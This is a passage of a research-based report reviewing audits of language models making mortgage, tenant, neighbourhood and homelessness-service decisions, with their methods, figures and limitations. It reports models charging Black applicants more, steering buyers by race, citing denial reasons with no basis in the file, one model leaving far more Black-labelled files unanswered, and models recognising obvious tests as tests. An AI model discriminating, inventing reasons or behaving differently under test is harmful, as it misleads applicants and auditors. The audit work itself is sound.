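| Group A | 750 | 650 | 50 (7.7%) |
| Group B | 500 | 500 | 100 (20%) |

The adverse impact ratio is 0.67, and the lender refuses good borrowers in group B more than twice as often as in group A. To equalise approval rates at 75%, the lender would have to approve 250 low-scoring people in group B, of whom 200 would default. Those 200 would have debts they could not pay and damaged credit records, so it is not at all clear that group B would benefit.

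A better model would not necessarily remove the conflict. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who would repay, 650 in one group and 500 in the other. It would wrongly refuse nobody, but the approval rates would still be 65% and 50%, a ratio of 0.77.

Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) argue in *Modernizing Fair Lending* that American regulators have paid too much attention to equal outcomes and too little to equal accuracy. Credit records contain less information about minority borrowers, so lenders make more mistakes about them. A lender could hide these mistakes by approving enough people from the group at random, which would equalise approval rates but give many of the loans to the wrong people. Caro and colleagues want regulators to measure both kinds of disparity and decide how much weight to give each. That is sensible, but their simulation can only show what regulators would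 give up under each choice of weights, not which choice is fair.

Using the online lender's data, Coots and colleagues calculated that adding race and gender to the risk model would correct its errors but lower approvals for Black applicants by about three percentage points and raise them for women by about 1.5 points. Adding race and gender would also be illegal, because it is disparate treatment.

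The choice of measure is easier for public benefits because the law defines who is eligible. An office has good reason to make sure that eligible people in one group don't lose their benefits more often than those in another. It has no reason to equalise approval rates between groups with different proportions of eligible people.

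## What audits of mortgage and credit decisions found

Four matched-pair audits from 2025 and 2026 gave language models the job of a mortgage underwriter, who decides whether to lend and at what interest rate. In two of them, most models treated Black applicants worse when the file stated their race. In the third, three of four models refused more applications from minority neighbourhoods than identical applications from white ones. The fourth found no difference between applicants with typically Black names and those with typically white names. None of the audits tested a lender's own system.

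### When the file states the applicant's race

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, started with 1,000 real applications from 2022 for ordinary 30-year loans on a main home. The applications came from the HMDA data, the public record of mortgage applications, outcomes and denial reasons that US lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. This record leaves out credit scores, so the researchers gave each application scores of 640 (fair), 715 (about average) and 790 (very good). They tested each score once with the applicant labelled Black and once with the applicant labelled white, making six versions of each application. For each version separately, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval or refusal and chose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

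GPT-4 Turbo approved about 96% of the white versions and 87% of the Black ones, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points had about the same effect. The model also set interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for the Black versions, which matched the effect of a 30-point drop in credit score. The adverse impact ratio for approvals is about 0.91, so the model passes the four-fifths rule, although it refused the Black versions roughly three times as often.

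The gaps were larger for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the rate gap 47 basis points. On an average loan of $334,000, that rate gap would cost a Black borrower about $35,000 in extra interest over 30 years. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) give the same main estimates in slides prepared for a January 2026 finance conference.

Hispanic applicants fared worse than applicants with no stated race, but the gaps were much smaller, at 1.2 points on approval and 12 basis points on the interest rate. The model approved 70-year-olds 1.6 points less often than 30-year-olds and charged them 17 basis points more. It showed no significant difference between men and women.

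The researchers then gave the Black and white versions to seven other models that were available in April 2024.

| Model | White versions approved | Black versions approved | Extra interest for Black versions (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | 35 |
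| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 24 |
| Llama 3 (two sizes) | 99–100% | 99–100% | 7 and 24 |

All eight models set higher prices for Black applicants, but three of them showed no significant gap in approvals. Testing approvals alone can therefore miss a difference in pricing, so a lender that uses a model for both should test both.

Claude 3 Opus also failed to give a usable answer for 26% of the Black versions after up to ten attempts, compared with less than 1% of the white versions. When the researchers allowed longer answers, it often wrote that race should play no part in a lending decision. The approval rates in the table exclude versions that got no usable answer. An applicant whose file gets no answer may face a delay, so testers should also count missing answers by group.

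*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) used 197 simulated applicant profiles whose incomes, debts, credit scores and loan sizes follow the pattern of real mortgage applications in one Federal Reserve district in 2019. It tested five models from mid-2024 that anyone could download and run: two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, Command R and the larger Command R+. Each model set an interest rate for each profile twice, once with the applicant labelled Black and once with the applicant labelled white.

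With the full profile, every model charged Black applicants more on average, by between 5 and 32 basis points. The rate differed by race in only 17% to 42% of profiles, so for some models the gap in those profiles was much larger than the average. The larger Llama model's average of 32 basis points came from 17% of profiles, which implies an average gap of nearly two percentage points in those profiles.

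The results were very different when the prompt gave only a credit score and a race. Command R charged Black applicants 97 basis points less in that case, but 23 more when it had the full profile. Mistral charged Black applicants with low scores higher rates but was also more confident about approving them. Its rates also varied with the role it was assigned. When the prompt contained little else, Mistral charged Black applicants 31 basis points more as a "white loan officer" and 37 less as a "Black loan officer". With the full profile, it charged them 14 and 7 basis points more, respectively.

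Cook and Kazinnik conclude that the models' racial gaps exceed those of human lenders. Their main benchmark is a 2022 study by Popick, which found that minority borrowers paid 13.1 basis points more on average, or 6.5 after adjusting for credit scores, debts and similar factors. Four of the five models had gaps above 6.5 basis points when given the full profile.

This comparison is shaky because the figures measure different things. Popick's figure describes what different people paid for real loans, while the models' figures describe responses to a racial label in the prompt, which a lender would have no lawful reason to include. The comparison also depends heavily on the benchmark. Hurtado and Sakong's *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (2024) found that minority borrowers paid almost the same as otherwise identical white borrowers, though their access to loans differed. The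 models' averages also come without margins of error. The audit gives good reason to keep race out of prompts, but it can't show that a model would treat borrowers worse than a loan officer does.

### When the file only hints at race

Bowen and colleagues found smaller gaps when they replaced the racial label with names, which are closer to what a real file contains. More than 80% of people in an earlier survey had perceived these names as Black or as white. GPT-4 Turbo approved applications with Black names 1.3 percentage points less often than those with white names and charged them 10 basis points more. Both gaps were statistically significant, but only 15% to 29% as large as those for stated race.

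In another experiment, the researchers placed each applicant in the city with either the highest or the lowest share of Black residents in their state. The model charged 6 basis points more in the city with the higher share, but approval rates did not differ significantly. In a dozen states, the two cities' Black shares differed by less than five percentage points, so the cue was very weak there. A city's name also carries information about its economy, which might explain some of the gap.

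Cook and Kazinnik used the applicant's university to signal race, comparing Howard with Brigham Young University (BYU), where less than 1% of students identify as Black. With the full profile, the models charged the Howard graduate between 1 and 16 basis points more. BYU is closely associated with the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so the pair differs in religion as well as race. A tester would need several universities on each side to separate the effects of race and religion.

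*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* found no detectable gap in another name test, which used 1,500 pairs of invented applications and 15 names for each group. The main model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, approved 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. By the method in the previous section, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 points. Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B also treated the two sets of names alike.

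That is strong evidence of equal treatment for these files, but many of them may have been too easy to decide. The researchers randomly paired incomes of $40,000 to $150,000 with loans of $200,000 to $1 million, so some applicants wanted a loan of many times their income and would be rejected whatever their name.

### The neighbourhood and the reasons for refusal

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) left out race and name and varied the neighbourhood instead. It used applications that lenders had refused in 2023 in California, Texas, New York, Georgia and Illinois. All came from census tracts (small areas used for official statistics) where at least half the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian.

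For each application, the researchers looked for a tract in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% white and had a similar income level (within 10%). They then gave the model two versions of the application, both with the applicant's real income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's price). The versions differed only in the two lines that gave the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area's and its percentage of minority residents.

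This produced 8,373 pairs. Four models answered both versions under four different prompts, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. The results here come from the plain prompt, because the other three added instructions against bias, which the later section on reducing a gap covers. The model could approve or deny, and had to explain a denial by choosing from the nine standard reasons in the HMDA data, such as credit history, collateral or "other".

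The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian tracts with white ones separately in each state, which made 15 comparisons per model.

| Model | Average extra denials for minority tracts (percentage points) | Comparisons with significantly more denials | Comparisons with significantly more reasons per denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
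| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama 3.1 denied 54.7% of the minority-tract versions and 34.0% of the white-tract versions, a difference of 20.6 points when calculated from unrounded rates. The adverse impact ratio was 0.69, well below the four-fifths threshold. This was the most extreme of 60 comparisons, so the typical gap is smaller. The averages in the table are also a little high because every comparison counts equally, although there are only 44 pairs from Black tracts in California and 1,690 from Hispanic tracts there. Weighting by number of pairs lowers Llama 3.1's average from 12.0 to about 10.4 points.

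Llama Open Finance is a version of Llama 3.1 with extra training on financial text. Its gap was somewhat smaller than Llama 3.1's but still large, so the extra training did not make the model safe to use.

The result for Mistral is the most useful one for testers because it shows a disparity that an audit of decisions alone would have missed. In New York's Hispanic tracts, the model denied 20.9% of each version. But when it denied both versions of an application, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority-tract version and 2.56 for the white-tract version. It gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the minority-tract denials and 7.7% of the white-tract ones, which implies 40 and 6 denials out of 78 in each group.

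The researchers were right to limit this comparison to applications that the model denied in both versions, because both sets of reasons then describe the same applicants. If they had compared all denials, the minority-tract group would have included applicants whom the model denied only in that version, and different reasons might have applied to them.

Many of the reasons the models gave for denials had no basis in the file. Llama 3.1 cited collateral in 39.7% of denials for Hispanic tracts in New York and 25.4% for the matching white tracts, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same. The finance model cited credit history in 52.6% of denials for Black tracts in Georgia and 45.9% for white tracts, but the prompt contained no information about credit history for either group.

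The researchers also compared the models' reasons with those the real lenders had given. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of reasons that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one. If a lender cites debt alone and the model cites debt and collateral, the similarity is 0.5. Average similarity was low, from 0.21 to 0.40. For three of the models, it was slightly lower for the minority-tract version, even though that was the version the lender had seen. So the models' extra reasons for minority tracts don't appear to come from the lenders' judgments of these applicants.

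### Why the reasons matter to someone who reapplies

Suppose a lender refuses a woman because her monthly debts are too high for her income. If the refusal letter gives that reason, she can pay off her car loan and apply again in six months. If it wrongly cites her credit history, she may spend those six months repairing her credit instead. If it says only "other", she can't tell what to fix or dispute.

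US credit rules require lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that giving "other" as a reason without explanation comes close to breaking them. They also cite Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis research that found human lenders, like the models, use "other" more often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants. The models cited collateral more often for applicants of colour, whereas lenders cited it less often.

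Bad reasons in refusal letters can widen a gap between groups that approval rates don't show. Applicants who give up after a useless letter don't appear in the next year's figures. Those who fix the wrong problem, reapply and are refused again count as new refusals. The model then seems to have assessed two weak applications, although its first letter helped cause the second refusal.

The number of reasons is a cruder measure than their content. Llama 3.1's largest difference was 2.46 reasons against 2.27, which few applicants would notice, and a longer list can help if it is accurate. Qwen gave between four and six of nine possible reasons for both versions, which gives applicants little guidance. Mistral's use of "other" and the finance model's invented credit problems are stronger evidence of harm.

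### How much weight the neighbourhood result can bear

The most important limitation of *Hidden in the Reasons* is that its prompt states the tract's minority percentage. The paper calls this a proxy for race, but it is close to an explicit racial label for the neighbourhood. A lender's prompt would be more likely to contain an address, which the model might not associate with race. The result should still concern any lender that feeds raw HMDA fields into a model, since those fields include the tract's minority share.

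The files also lacked credit scores, savings and employment history, because the public data don't include them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood because the files contained little else. In Cook and Kazinnik's audit, adding financial details narrowed the gap for some models but widened it for the larger Llama.

Lenders had refused every application in the sample. Bowen and colleagues found larger gaps among weaker applications, so the average gap across all applicants would probably be smaller than the one reported here.

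Two other features of the design could have widened or narrowed the gap. The tract's income changed slightly along with its minority share, so a small part of the gap might be a response to income. Testing a few hundred pairs in which only the minority share changed would show whether it is. The researchers also sent every prompt in one generic chat format instead of the format each model had learned in training, and this mismatch can alter how closely a model follows its instructions.

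### A group signal inside a model with equal outputs

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* found that Gemma treated Black and white names alike, then examined the model's internal workings. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers compared these numbers for the two versions of each application and averaged the differences. The average difference grew through almost all of Gemma's 48 layers and nearly vanished in the last one. So the model contained information about the names that it did not use in its decisions.

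To test whether this signal could affect a decision, the researchers took 32 applications with white names that Gemma had approved and shifted the numbers in the model's middle layers towards the pattern for Black names. The strongest shift turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Shifting applications with Black names towards the pattern for white names had little effect. In Qwen, decisions for Black names changed most easily. The test was inconclusive for Llama 3.1 because the model stopped giving coherent answers.

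The pushes were up to 40 times as strong as the natural difference between the two sets of names. In the 1,500 pairs, the difference at its natural strength left Gemma's decisions practically unchanged. An equally strong push in the opposite direction did not turn approvals of Black applicants into denials, and differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect. This suggests that a push of that size does not by itself break the model and make it deny applicants. But the same-group differences were smaller to begin with, so multiplying them by 40 produced a weaker push. A random push of the same size would have been a better control.

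The experiment shows that Gemma's outputs were equal because the model did not use information it still had, so a different prompt or a new version might lead it to use that information. This does not show that Gemma discriminates, since any model that understands names will have some internal trace of what they suggest, and only the decisions affect applicants. A lender that passes an output test can claim equal treatment for the prompt, cue and model version it tested, and should repeat the test when any of them changes. The paper recommends also testing a model's internals, but this requires access to them, so a lender that rents a closed model would depend on the company that makes it.

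### How far the results carry over to other models

Llama 3.1 8B appears in three of the four audits, with three different results:

| Audit | Group cue | Credit score in the file? | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and Kazinnik | Stated race | Yes | Rates 5 basis points higher for Black applicants |
| *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* | Name | Yes | No detectable gap in approvals |
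| Agarwal and colleagues | Tract's minority share | No | Denials 12.0 points higher for minority tracts |

The model is the same, so the differences must come from the tests. The missing credit score, the explicit minority percentage and the weak applications are all plausible causes of the large gap in the last row, but nobody has yet varied them one at a time. Until someone does, calling Llama 3.1 fair or unfair in mortgage lending means little unless the prompt and the applicants are specified.

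If one model's results vary this much, predictions about other models are even less certain. None of these audits tested a model that was at the frontier in late 2026. Bowen and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, and the two audits from 2026 used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The audits do not show gaps shrinking steadily in larger or newer models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's approval gap fell from 32 points to 8 between its 2023 and 2024 versions, but GPT-4 had no significant gap and the newer GPT-4 Turbo had one of 8.5 points. Claude 3 Opus had a larger approval gap than the smaller Sonnet, and the larger Llama 3.1 had a larger rate gap than the smaller one when given the full profile. The direction of the gaps may also have changed. In the tests of 2026 models by Lukk and by Bhargava and colleagues, which covered requests for money and choices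 between candidates, the models more often leaned slightly towards minority groups. The gap sizes in the mortgage audits are therefore not reliable estimates for a current frontier model.

The results are more directly relevant to a lender that runs a small open model on its own computers. Cook and Kazinnik expect banks to prefer this arrangement because it keeps customers' data in-house, though they say that letting a language model make lending decisions directly is not standard practice. A bank that installed one of the tested models in 2024 and never replaced it would still be using the same model, but with its own prompt and files.

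An audit of any model, old or new, can miss a gap between groups if it measures only approvals, uses only names to signal group membership, or includes few borderline cases.

### Why these audits do not measure disparate impact

The two versions in each matched pair describe the same finances, so the file effect is zero by design. *Hidden in the Reasons* includes no files from applicants in white neighbourhoods, only minority-tract files with a white tract's details added.

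Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that minority applicants tend to have significantly lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they own. The automated underwriting systems that lenders already use do not take race into account, yet they approve minority applicants less often than white ones. Because real applicants' files differ, a language model could pass every matched-pair test in this section and still approve minority applicants less often.

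Of these audits, a further experiment by Bowen and colleagues comes closest to an outcome test. They used 1,000 loans from 2022 for which they could find the borrower's real credit score by matching HMDA data with records from Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys mortgages. They then had GPT-4 Turbo suggest an interest rate for each borrower, first without information about race and then with the borrower's actual race in the prompt.

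The model suggested rates 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers on average when the prompt omitted race, and the gap rose to 68 when the prompt included it. So roughly 30 of the 68 basis points came from the files and the other 38 from the racial label. A matched-pair test would measure only the 38, and a lender that deleted the label would still have a gap of 30.

Most of those 30 basis points disappeared after adjusting for credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio, and the remaining 5.5 were not statistically distinguishable from zero. This suggests the model was responding to ordinary measures of risk. As the previous section explained, an adjustment like this does not test whether those measures predict repayment equally well for both groups.

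Bowen and colleagues argue that Black and white borrowers fell behind on their payments at similar rates, but their sample is too small to support much of a conclusion. They estimate that Black borrowers were 1.1 percentage points more likely to fall behind, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +9 points. About 10% of all borrowers fell behind, so the true rate for Black borrowers could be nearly twice the white rate or far below it.

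Even this experiment did not use a real applicant pool, because lenders had approved all 1,000 loans. It can't show whom the model would have refused. A mortgage lender could find out by running the model on all of last year's applications with race removed, then comparing the results by race, using the data it already collects for HMDA. Outside researchers can't do the same with the public data, which contain no credit scores.

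## What audits in housing, public benefits and criminal justice found

A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but decisions about housing, benefits and criminal cases often can't be checked against a later outcome. For example, there is no record of which neighbourhood suits a family or which of two homeless households should get the only available flat.

A matched-pair test still works in these fields, since identical cases should get the same result, whatever that result is. An outcome test is harder to interpret because, if a model ranks one group's households lower, the tester needs an independent measure of need to know whether the model misjudged them. Scarcity complicates both tests, because a small difference in scores can decide which of 50 households get the five available flats.

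Recent models rated Black tenants slightly higher than otherwise identical white tenants, while older chatbots often directed home buyers to areas where more people of their own race lived. Studies of benefits and criminal cases also found group differences, but most were small, came from old models or could not be compared with a reliable right answer. Only one study examined a language model that public offices were using, in software that removes signs of race from police reports.

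### Rating tenants with identical finances

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 18 models to score an application for a $1,500-a-month flat from 0 to 100. Every applicant earned $60,000 a year, had a credit score of 680 and good references, and had not missed any rent in five years. The prompts varied the applicant's race (Black or white), gender, age (young or old), citizenship (Western or non-Western) and whether they had a degree, which produced 32 profiles. Each model rated each profile ten times.

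The average rating was 88.5. Black applicants scored 1.6 points higher than white applicants (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.0), and all 18 models rated Black applicants higher. Women scored 0.7 points higher than men, and graduates scored 1.2 points higher than non-graduates. Age and citizenship made almost no difference on average.

The paper's title refers to white men without degrees, who averaged 86.6, 3.6 points below Black women with degrees. That gap equals the sum of the three separate effects (1.62 + 0.72 + 1.22 = 3.56), so the combination does not seem to carry a penalty beyond the effect of each trait. In 10 of the 18 models, some other group came last.

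It is hard to say how many tenancies these differences would affect. Every applicant had the same strong finances, so the gap would probably matter little to a landlord who accepts anyone above 75, and more to one who picks only the top scorer. The gap might be larger for weaker applicants, as it was in one of the mortgage audits, but the experiment didn't include any.

Stating the applicant's race may also produce a preference that a name does not. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, changed only the applicant's name in 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, although the method detected gaps they had planted in the data. They did not test housing.

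### What a tenant score can leave out

The best-known American lawsuit about automated tenant screening shows what a matched-pair test can miss, although it did not involve a language model. In spring 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman hoping to move into a flat in Massachusetts, received an email saying that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy (Fortune, 2024). The service used an algorithm from SafeRent Solutions, which scores rental applicants for landlords.

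Louis and others sued SafeRent Solutions in 2022, arguing that its score put Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers at a disadvantage. *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a case summary from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Cohen Milstein, describes two main complaints. One was that the score used credit history, including debts unrelated to rent. The summary cites 2021 median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. The other was that the score ignored vouchers, although public housing authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. If the rent were $1,500, the tenant would owe about $405.

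Changing the name on an application would not reveal either problem. Both belong to the file effect, and the second also suggests a less discriminatory alternative: counting the voucher. To test a language model that does the same job, an auditor could run each file with and without a voucher. If the voucher covers most of the rent and approvals do not rise, the model is probably overlooking it.

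SafeRent argued that it was not liable because landlords made the final decision, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. The US Justice Department and the plaintiffs replied that the score still affected people's access to housing. In July 2023 the judge let the Fair Housing Act claims proceed, finding that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that landlords relied solely on the score. Plaintiffs could make the same argument against a company that sells recommendations written by a language model.

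The parties settled for $2.275 million, and the judge approved the deal in November 2024. SafeRent admitted no fault. For five years, it may not include its score, or any accept-or-decline recommendation based on a score, in certain reports, including those on voucher holders. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that customers who request a score must also certify that the applicant has no publicly funded voucher. Because the case settled, no court decided how large the racial gap was or whether SafeRent could justify it.

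### Chatbots that recommend neighbourhoods

Steering means directing home-seekers towards or away from an area because of their race or another protected characteristic, and the Fair Housing Act forbids it. Fair housing groups test estate agents for steering by sending them pairs of similar buyers of different races. Researchers have adapted this method to test chatbots.

In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*, Liu, So and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-4 168,000 prompts about renting or buying in ten large American cities where most residents belong to minority groups. They found that the model steered users by race and recommended that minority home-seekers look in areas with fewer opportunities. They also describe "default whiteness", in which users who didn't state their race got recommendations most like those for white users.

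In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026), Samad, Lam and colleagues at the National Fair Housing Alliance extended the test to seven models, with prompts about Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. The prompts described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or left race out, and asked for five ZIP codes. Some added a preference, such as a short commute or a good area for a family. The researchers ran each combination 20 times, counted how often the model recommended each ZIP code, and calculated the correlation between those counts and the share of each ZIP code's residents who were of a given race. A positive correlation for Black buyers means that the model tended to recommend ZIP codes to them more often when a larger share of the residents were Black.

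When the prompt gave only the buyer's race, at least one of the seven models steered buyers in every combination of race and city. One model alone is weak evidence, because if seven models that don't steer are each tested at the 5% significance level, at least one will appear to steer about 30% of the time. For Black buyers in Chicago, Houston and New York, usually only one model steered. The evidence is stronger for Los Angeles, where more models steered Black buyers and the correlations were much higher.

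Adding a preference usually increased the number of models that steered. For Black families in Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested majority-Black ZIP codes on the South Side, many of which scored poorly on an index of income, employment and similar measures. When the buyer was white or Hispanic, or the request didn't state a race, the same family request mostly produced North Side ZIP codes, which generally scored better.

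This comparison is the audit's clearest evidence of steering. There may be no correct neighbourhood for a family, and some Black families would prefer a mostly Black area, but none of the prompts asked for one. The correlations for a single group are less informative, because a model that recommends white areas to white buyers may be recommending them to everyone. The "default whiteness" that Liu and colleagues found makes this a real possibility.

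Requests that specified a budget and a commuting distance produced little steering outside Houston. Samad and colleagues suggest that models steer when they have to interpret what a preference means for a particular kind of person. That fits the results, since a commuting distance needs less interpretation than a sense of community. But the test used only four sets of preferences, which also differed in many other ways.

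Houston was the exception in other respects. When the prompt included a preference, the models steered Black buyers there away from Black areas rather than towards them. When the researchers asked the models to work out the user's priorities before answering, the models recommended whiter areas to Black and Hispanic buyers there. A developer who tested a chatbot only in Chicago would have learned little about how it treats buyers in Houston.

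As of late 2026, the seven models are all at least a generation old, and the prompts stated the buyer's race outright. Subtler cues may have less effect. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) cites earlier work that found no significant difference in recommended places to live between users who wrote in AAVE and those who wrote in standard English.

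### Choosing from a fixed list of flats

A property website may instead give a model a list of available flats and ask for the best five. A tester can then check the answer against the flats the model didn't choose. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, did this with 150 invented renters in New York and 120 real listings for each. Every renter had a maximum rent, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. Lo tested each request in four versions: one neutral, two with different names, and one that disclosed a housing voucher.

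Three recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, treated renters of different identities almost identically. Of 48 planned comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference in measures such as rent, commute and broken requirements. Another 105 comparisons showed no significant difference in the kinds of neighbourhood recommended. No model refused to help or withheld information because of the renter's identity.

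For Luna, which answered the most requests, adding a name changed the rent by $5 to $8 a month relative to the cheapest suitable flats. The published p-values imply a margin of error of about ±$25, so the test rules out large gaps but not a gap of $15 or $20.

The only significant result was that Claude Opus 5 recommended flats about $28 a month cheaper to voucher holders. Lo does not count this as a finding, because the answers varied more when the same request was repeated than when the renter's identity changed. This rule is questionable because random variation averages out over many renters, but a consistent difference between groups remains, even if it is small. Here the difference favoured voucher holders, but the rule would also exclude a consistent $28 penalty.

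Another weakness is that Luna failed to give a usable answer to 4.7% of neutral requests but only 2.4% of those with the second name. Lo calculated that, in the worst case, the missing answers could have produced rent gaps of more than $100 a month in either direction. Gaps that large are unlikely, but the calculation gives less support to the finding of equal treatment than Lo suggests.

Lo's results differ from those of the steering audits but don't contradict them. Lo tested newer models, used names or vouchers instead of stated race, and supplied a fixed list instead of asking an open question. Any of these changes could explain the different results. Lo says the study did not include the open-ended comparison that would settle the matter. Developers should therefore use the test that matches their product.

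Luna treated groups equally, but in 39% of its recommendations, the list contained another flat that was cheaper and closer to work and had at least as many bedrooms. The better flat was typically $900 a month cheaper. That amount is a larger share of a poor renter's income, so a model that makes the same mistake for everyone can still do more harm to a group with lower incomes.

### Predicting who will find housing

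Outreach workers write notes after each meeting with someone on the street, and a language model could use those notes to predict who will find housing. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, tried this with records of 471 people whom a non-profit had met at least monthly from 2019 to 2021. The model predicted which of four outcomes would be the best each person reached by 2021: staying on the street; another temporary place, such as a hospital; a shelter or transitional housing; or permanent supportive housing.

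For each outcome, the researchers calculated the true-positive rate, which is the share of people with that outcome for whom the model predicted it. They then measured how far each racial or gender group's rate was from the overall rate. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained further on past cases, the largest gap was 0.209 without the notes and 0.097 with a summary of them. Accuracy fell slightly, from 70.2% to 68.6%.

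Measuring each group against the overall rate understates the differences between groups. If women make up a fifth of the people with some outcome and their rate is 0.209 below the overall rate, then men's rate is about 0.05 above it, and the difference between women and men is 0.26.

The improvement could easily be chance. The test set was 15% of the clients, or about 70 people. Men outnumbered women by about four to one, which leaves roughly 14 women spread over four outcomes. If four women moved into supportive housing, changing the prediction for one of them would shift their rate by 25 percentage points.

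In another experiment, the researchers drew the model's attention to the strongest predictor, the best housing a client had reached before 2019. The largest gap rose from 0.097 to 0.470 in the version with notes but fell from 0.209 to 0.157 in the version without them. Lee and colleagues think the extra emphasis upset a balance that the model had learned, but random variation in a tiny sample explains the changes at least as well. Their conclusion that agencies can safely add note summaries needs a much larger test, and they acknowledge that longer, less heavily redacted notes might give different results.

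The "right answers" in this test are also flawed, because they record where people ended up, not what they needed. If the housing system had unfairly passed over some women, a model that predicted those outcomes would count as accurate. A fairer comparison would need an independent judgment of each person's needs.

### Ranking households for scarce help

American cities usually have more homeless households than places to offer them, so they rank households by vulnerability. Many use a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which turns answers about housing history, health and social support into a score. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether language models could do the ranking, using real questionnaires from 1,584 households in St. Louis.

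The researchers ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on their own computers to keep the data private. The models compared households two at a time, and an algorithm combined the results into a ranking. The researchers then repeated the whole process.

| Households | Correlation between two Llama rankings | Correlation between two DeepSeek rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults (325) | 0.25 | 0.48 |
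| Families (698) | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people (561) | 0.20 | 0.03 |

If a city has places for a tenth of its households, a correlation of 0.25 means that only about a fifth of the households in the first ranking's top tenth would also be in the second's, compared with a tenth if the second group were chosen by lottery. This assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

The models' outputs also correlated weakly with the official VI-SPDAT scores, with coefficients from −0.20 to 0.22. This does not prove the models wrong, because critics have accused the VI-SPDAT of bias against some groups, and it did not predict well which families and young people received intensive help. However, a city can explain how it calculates a VI-SPDAT score, and the score does not depend on which day someone runs the software.

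Pokharel and colleagues did not compare racial or gender groups, but their result affects how such a comparison should be run. Rankings from such a model vary so much between runs that a tester would have to repeat the ranking many times and count how often each group gets a place. A nearly random ranking might easily pass that test, since a lottery favours no group, and still leave the most vulnerable people without housing.

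Larger models may be more consistent. In a simpler task, the researchers gave eight models, including GPT-4, ten pairs of households and asked them to choose one from each pair for longer-term housing. Each model mostly made the same choices across ten runs. The task used short tables instead of full questionnaires, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the models.

When households compete directly, their order in the prompt can matter too. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. In Lukk's audit of requests for financial help, switching from rating to ranking reversed the direction of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran reproduced this reversal with Lukk's materials but found no sign of it in hiring, lending or triage, so it may be specific to charitable aid.

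The newer study also helps explain why the models in Lukk's study split money equally between people who differed only in name. Its five models always rated two applicants equally when they differed only in race or only in a hobby. This suggests that the models were ignoring an irrelevant detail, although they also recognised these obvious tests as tests almost every time.

In Lukk's study, the reason for someone's need affected the models roughly ten times as much as race or gender did. Some applicants for rent money had lost their jobs after weak sales, while others had quit or been fired for missing shifts because of drinking. The models gave priority to people whose problems came from outside causes, much as the public does in surveys.

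A charity might accept those priorities, but a benefits office should not if its rules disregard fault. The priorities could also create a disparate impact even if the model does not respond to race. If caseworkers mention drinking or quitting a job more often in one group's files, the model will rank that group lower.

### Advice about who qualifies for benefits

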